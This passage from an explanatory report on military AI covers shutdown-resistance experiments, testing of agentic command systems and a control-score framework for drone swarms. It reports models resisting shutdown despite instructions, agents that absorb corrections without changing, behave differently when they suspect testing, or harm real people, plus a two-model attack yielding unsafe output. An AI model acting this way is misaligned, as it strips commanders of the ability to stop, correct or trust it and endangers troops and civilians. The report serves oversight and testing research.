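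The argument from novelty is the most convincing of these. A planner that learned to guard the bridge instead of the column will look obedient until the column turns back, and an enemy who discovers the flaw can force the column to do so. The argument from fiction is much weaker, because even if stories influence models in general, a story about a rogue drone may not affect a model that is planning a supply route. CNAS concedes that there has been little research into whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. For now, its case rests on mechanisms that researchers have seen elsewhere and on a reasonable guess that war would trigger them.

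### The case that the tests exaggerate

In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter argues that some researchers overstate the danger because their tests don't resemble responsible deployment. Several studies put off-the-shelf language models in charge of national security crises and found that they escalated unpredictably, often to nuclear war. Panter reports a counter-study in which small additions to the prompt, such as an instruction to "be cautious", significantly reduced escalation. A system that a defence ministry designed for the purpose, with its own safety controls, should do better still. Panter also warns that excessive fear could give less scrupulous rivals an advantage.

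The shutdown experiments support much of this. Clearer instructions removed nearly all the resistance in GPT-5 and o3, and a signature check cut Fable 5's failures on the terminal tasks from 23 per cent to none. An army that gives its machines clear orders and a way to verify who issued them has good reason to expect failure rates far below the headline figures.

Prompts have limits, however. According to *The Law of Stop*, an instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs", and Grok 4 kept resisting under instructions that were enough for the other two models. An instruction to be cautious also creates a new risk of divergence, because the planner may hesitate when a commander has ordered an attack at dawn. The better an instruction works, the more it matters that someone remembers to include it. Even AISI, whose job is testing such models, didn't think to tell its agents to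 leave real people alone.

Panter also assumes that deployment will be responsible. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be the right judgment in a race with China, but it makes the Pentagon less likely to wait for the specially designed systems Panter has in mind.

Critics of the experiments have a stronger case when they question how often machines would disobey orders in the field. *The Law of Stop* acknowledges that the dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested and that nobody has real-world base rates. Without those rates, no one can responsibly say whether a fielded planner will defy one order in a hundred or one in a million.

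How closely a test resembles deployment also depends on the type of system. AISI's conditions were unlike anything a company offers the public, but they were close to what a military cyber unit would want: a highly capable agent with open internet access, no misuse filters and orders to break into a network. The July incident is therefore fairly direct evidence about such a unit. It is weaker evidence about a planner that schedules lorries and can only send proposals to an officer. It has almost no bearing on a cheap munition with a fixed recognition network, which can have the wrong goal but could not plan to protect it.

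CNAS expects pressure to relax such restrictions as models improve, because a planner is more useful when it can read more intelligence and send orders itself. If an army removes the officer's review to save ten minutes, a planner whose objective once led it to make bad proposals will start directing lorries and drones in pursuit of that objective.

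## How the reliability of command over AI is tested

Before an army lets an AI planner direct lorries and drones without an officer's review, it needs good reason to think the planner will obey orders in battle. A record of obeying every recall order in 500 exercises is a reason to trust the planner in war only if battles resemble the exercises in the ways that matter. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that the inference from exercises to battle is weak for AI agents, so an army can run every test its rules require and still not know what the system will do in the field.

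In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from American, British and NATO documents and identified the assumptions behind them.

### What ordinary testing assumes

Testers can't try every situation, so they sort situations into classes and try an example from each. This assumes they can specify the system's behaviour well enough for one example to represent its class. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that moves units around a theatre of war. It might move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or remove the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both actions reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

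Testers also assume that the system stays the same, but an agent's memory changes as it works. Because each step depends on the last, small differences between two runs can grow into different plans. The agent may also reorder its priorities. Doing so in response to new intelligence is part of its job, but it may also do so because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two cases may look exactly the same from outside.

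Tests of separate parts are useful only if the parts behave similarly when they work together. Three agents could produce plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance that are each sound on their own but assume the same troops are in three different places. Safety may not carry over to the combined system either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

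The last assumption is that an officer can supervise the system, which takes time, authority and an accurate idea of what it is doing. When a system is usually right, officers tend to check it less. An approval rate of 99 per cent may mean that the system's proposals are excellent or that officers have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when officers reject a proposal and why.

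### An agent that keeps the map at sea

In one scenario, the ships in a naval task group share a map of the vessels and aircraft around them, and an AI agent maintains it. The agent decides which radars, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports to consult, and it carries the map over from one watch of officers to the next.

Suppose testers run the exercise with and without a jammer to measure how much a jammer harms the map. When the jammer is on, the agent consults allied reports instead of radar. If the map gets worse, the testers can't tell whether the jamming or the agent's poor choice of substitutes caused it. To find out, they need a log of every source the agent consulted and enough runs to compare similar cases.

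An agent's behavior can also change after it has passed its tests, because it remembers. For example, on Monday night it might detect a faint contact, infer that the contact is a fishing boat, and pass this inference to the next watch along with the sensor readings, without marking which is which. By Wednesday the agent may be ignoring the contact, and the officers on duty can't see why. Because nobody has updated the software, nothing triggers a new test, even though the agent no longer behaves as it did when it passed. Wiping its memory would restore the tested system, but would also remove what the navy wanted the agent to remember.

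Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version of the agent that passed testing, and regularly giving it a sample of the real inputs. Suppose the copy labels a contact unknown and the agent at sea labels it a fishing boat. If the difference is greater than the agent's normal variation between runs, the likely cause is the memory of the agent at sea. Officers can then correct the entry in that memory, but they also have to find every conclusion the agent drew from it.

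Most of the other proposed remedies would narrow what an army promises about an agent. The army would certify it for one role under stated conditions, as makers of driverless cars specify the roads, weather and speeds their cars can handle. Testers would judge the agent's steps as well as its final answer. A separate program would block forbidden actions. Test results would expire on a set date, and a named official would be responsible for renewing them.

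This advice is sensible, but it is based on public documents and a dozen interviews, not on trials of the methods on a military system. A battlefield is also much harder to specify than a road, because there is an enemy. Some of the proposed tools are fragile. Language models can judge long records of an agent's steps, but in one study, rewriting the agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether officers can supervise such systems.

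### Three thousand trials

Even a system that met all these assumptions would need a lot of testing. If a planner disobeys a fraction *p* of orders and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need so many trials that a planner with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

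0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Dividing three by a claimed failure rate gives roughly the number of trials, all without failure, needed to support the claim. If an AI planner obeys every order in 500 one-order exercises, the testers can conclude only that it probably disobeys less than about 1 order in 167. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, they need 3,000 perfect trials, or about 4,700 with only one failure. A claim of 1 in a million requires three million perfect trials, which is possible only in simulation.

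The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and see no failures. If the planner's obedience depends entirely on the scenario, the testers have 30 independent results, not 3,000, and can rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent.

The figure is even less useful against an enemy who adapts. The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including unintended ones. Three thousand trials measure reliability under the testers' conditions. If the planner fails in one situation in a thousand and the enemy learns to create that situation, the planner may fail every time. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but a real enemy has longer to search for such situations and isn't limited by the test budget.

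Software updates can make test results out of date before testing is finished. At 100 trials a day, 3,000 trials take a month, so if a planner is updated weekly, no single version completes them. Results from earlier versions are still some evidence if the changes are small, but nobody can be sure that a small change to a model's weights will have a small effect. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests after changes to check that critical safety features still work, and tests showing that engineers can reprogram the system rapidly. Both requirements are reasonable, but every rapid fix makes the earlier results less relevant.

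A model that can tell it is being tested, as some models in the misalignment experiments apparently could, may behave differently on real missions. Even three million trials would then measure only its behaviour in tests. Feeding the model recorded inputs from real missions should make a test harder to recognise, although it might still notice that its actions have no effect on the inputs.

### Sahoo's control score

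Sahoo proposes measuring control during the mission as well as before it. The framework names six ways in which commanders can lose control of AI agents and gives each a measure between 0 and 1, where 1 is full control. The control score is the lowest of the six:

score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆).

Sahoo's example is an imaginary mission in which eight drones at a river crossing receive false sensor data. The numbers are invented, not taken from a trial.

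| Failure | What the measure tracks | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence: the agent misreads an order | Match between the intended meaning and the agent's reading | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correction absorption: it accepts a correction but barely changes | How much of the intended change happens | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Belief resistance: it trusts its own evidence over its commander | Gap between their confidence in key judgments | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
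| Commitment irreversibility: small steps add up to something nobody can undo | How much of a fixed budget for such steps remains | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| State divergence: the commander's picture of the agent is out of date | Time since the last confirmed update | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cascade severance: agents react to one another until the commander loses the group | Share of agents that respond and follow orders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
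| **Control score** | The lowest of the six | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

The mission's score starts at 0.92, which counts as normal. When the false data arrives at 23 minutes, the score falls to 0.64, so the commander watches the drones more closely. At 28 minutes, one drone makes only 40 per cent of the change she orders. The score falls to 0.58, and a program outside the drones' planning limits all of them to reversible actions. She then has that drone discard what it learned from the false source, which raises the score to 0.71 at 33 minutes. It reaches 0.86 at 45 minutes, after a scheduled check. If it had fallen below 0.4, the drones would have needed approval for every action, and below 0.2 they would have returned home, held position or powered down.

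The invented numbers don't follow a single rule. At 28 minutes Sahoo divides the disobedient drone's 40 per cent by a target of 60 per cent, which gives 0.67, but the figures at the start and at 33 minutes imply a target of 100 per cent. With that target the score would have been 0.40, on the edge of the band where every action needs approval. Because 0.67 is also above the alert level of 0.6 for that measure, the commander would get no specific warning that a drone was ignoring most of her order. The budget for irreversible steps also doesn't refill on its own, so the score could reach 0.86 only if she had granted the drones a larger budget, which the story doesn't mention.

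#### Could anyone measure this in combat?

The time since the last update is easy to measure, because each drone needs only a clock. A drone can also count its irreversible steps while out of contact, if somebody has scored every type of action beforehand. The scores will be rough, since moving a drone 500 metres may be harmless in one place and reveal an ambush in another.

Testers can measure the effect of a correction when the order is specific, such as "take all your cameras off that target", but not when it is "be more careful near the village", because nobody has said how much change that means. How well the agent interprets orders is even harder to measure. Before deployment, a panel can write down what each test order means and compare the agent's interpretation with that. Nobody has time to do this for new orders in a battle, and Sahoo acknowledges that there is no settled way to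 calculate the distance between two meanings.

A deeper flaw in the belief measure is that it tracks disagreement between the commander and the drone rather than error. The score falls when the enemy has deceived the commander and the drone is right, but stays high when the enemy has deceived both in the same way. The group measure requires contact with every drone, and headquarters may be unable to tell a jammed drone from one that is ignoring its orders.

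Taking the lowest of the six measures as the score is cautious, since five good readings can't offset a bad one, but it also makes false alarms common. If each measure independently read too low one time in twenty, at least one would be too low about 26 per cent of the time. An enemy needs to lower only one measure, and jamming may be enough, because a drone that misses a scheduled update must restrict itself to reversible actions. Sahoo recognises this danger and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. That would make the score harder to manipulate precisely, but an enemy who jams every update doesn't need to know the thresholds.

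The clock, the budget and the correction measure seem worth trying now for concrete orders. Sahoo accepts that all six measures need calibrating with real data. Until then, nobody knows how a score of 0.7 relates to the chance that a drone will disobey.

### What is public about trials under jamming and deception

Details of the 2012 spoofing test at White Sands are public largely because a university ran it. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit held a four-day trial in Alaska, where companies flew prototype attack drones and soldiers tried to stop them electronically. Some drones missed their targets or crashed, and the soldiers struggled to bring drones down. A few prototype flights can't establish a failure rate, but they help correct the impression given by manufacturers' announcements.

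Outsiders are finding it harder to learn about such tests. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has ended its public reports on weapons testing and cut the independent office that produced them. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics expect expensive mistakes. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, has archived the office's older reports because they had become much harder to find.

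The cuts affect the military's own knowledge as well as the public's. Congress's watchdog found that staff reductions let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). An officer can't work around a drone's weakness to jamming if nobody recorded it. In October the watchdog also reported that AI weapons projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets.

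### The dispute over compressed testing

In his June 2026 letter about the directive, Senator Gallego warned that a hasty update could lead to accidents that kill American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host US forces. He also warned that an enemy might cause such an accident on purpose. For example, an enemy might trick an American drone into attacking a village near a US base abroad. The host government might then close the base, which would hurt the United States far more than losing the drone. Ordinary tests of hit rates wouldn't measure that risk.

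Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. He asked about friendly fire, including attacks that follow bad advice from AI software. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied enemies' interest in provoking incidents, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

The memorandum he was responding to calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also orders more testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and planned a test range that Congress still has to fund. ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes these measures. According to LawAI, Congress's defence act for 2026 also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that the updated directive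 might relax its requirements only for non-lethal or lower-risk systems, which would address part of Gallego's concern.

There is a case for fielding AI agents quickly. Richard and colleagues point out that some evidence about them can come only from real use, so an army that waited for complete proof would never field them. It could start with a few units in limited roles and expand as results came in. But this approach requires independent testers to collect the results and the authority to withdraw a system that performs badly, and the Pentagon has been cutting its testers while speeding up fielding.
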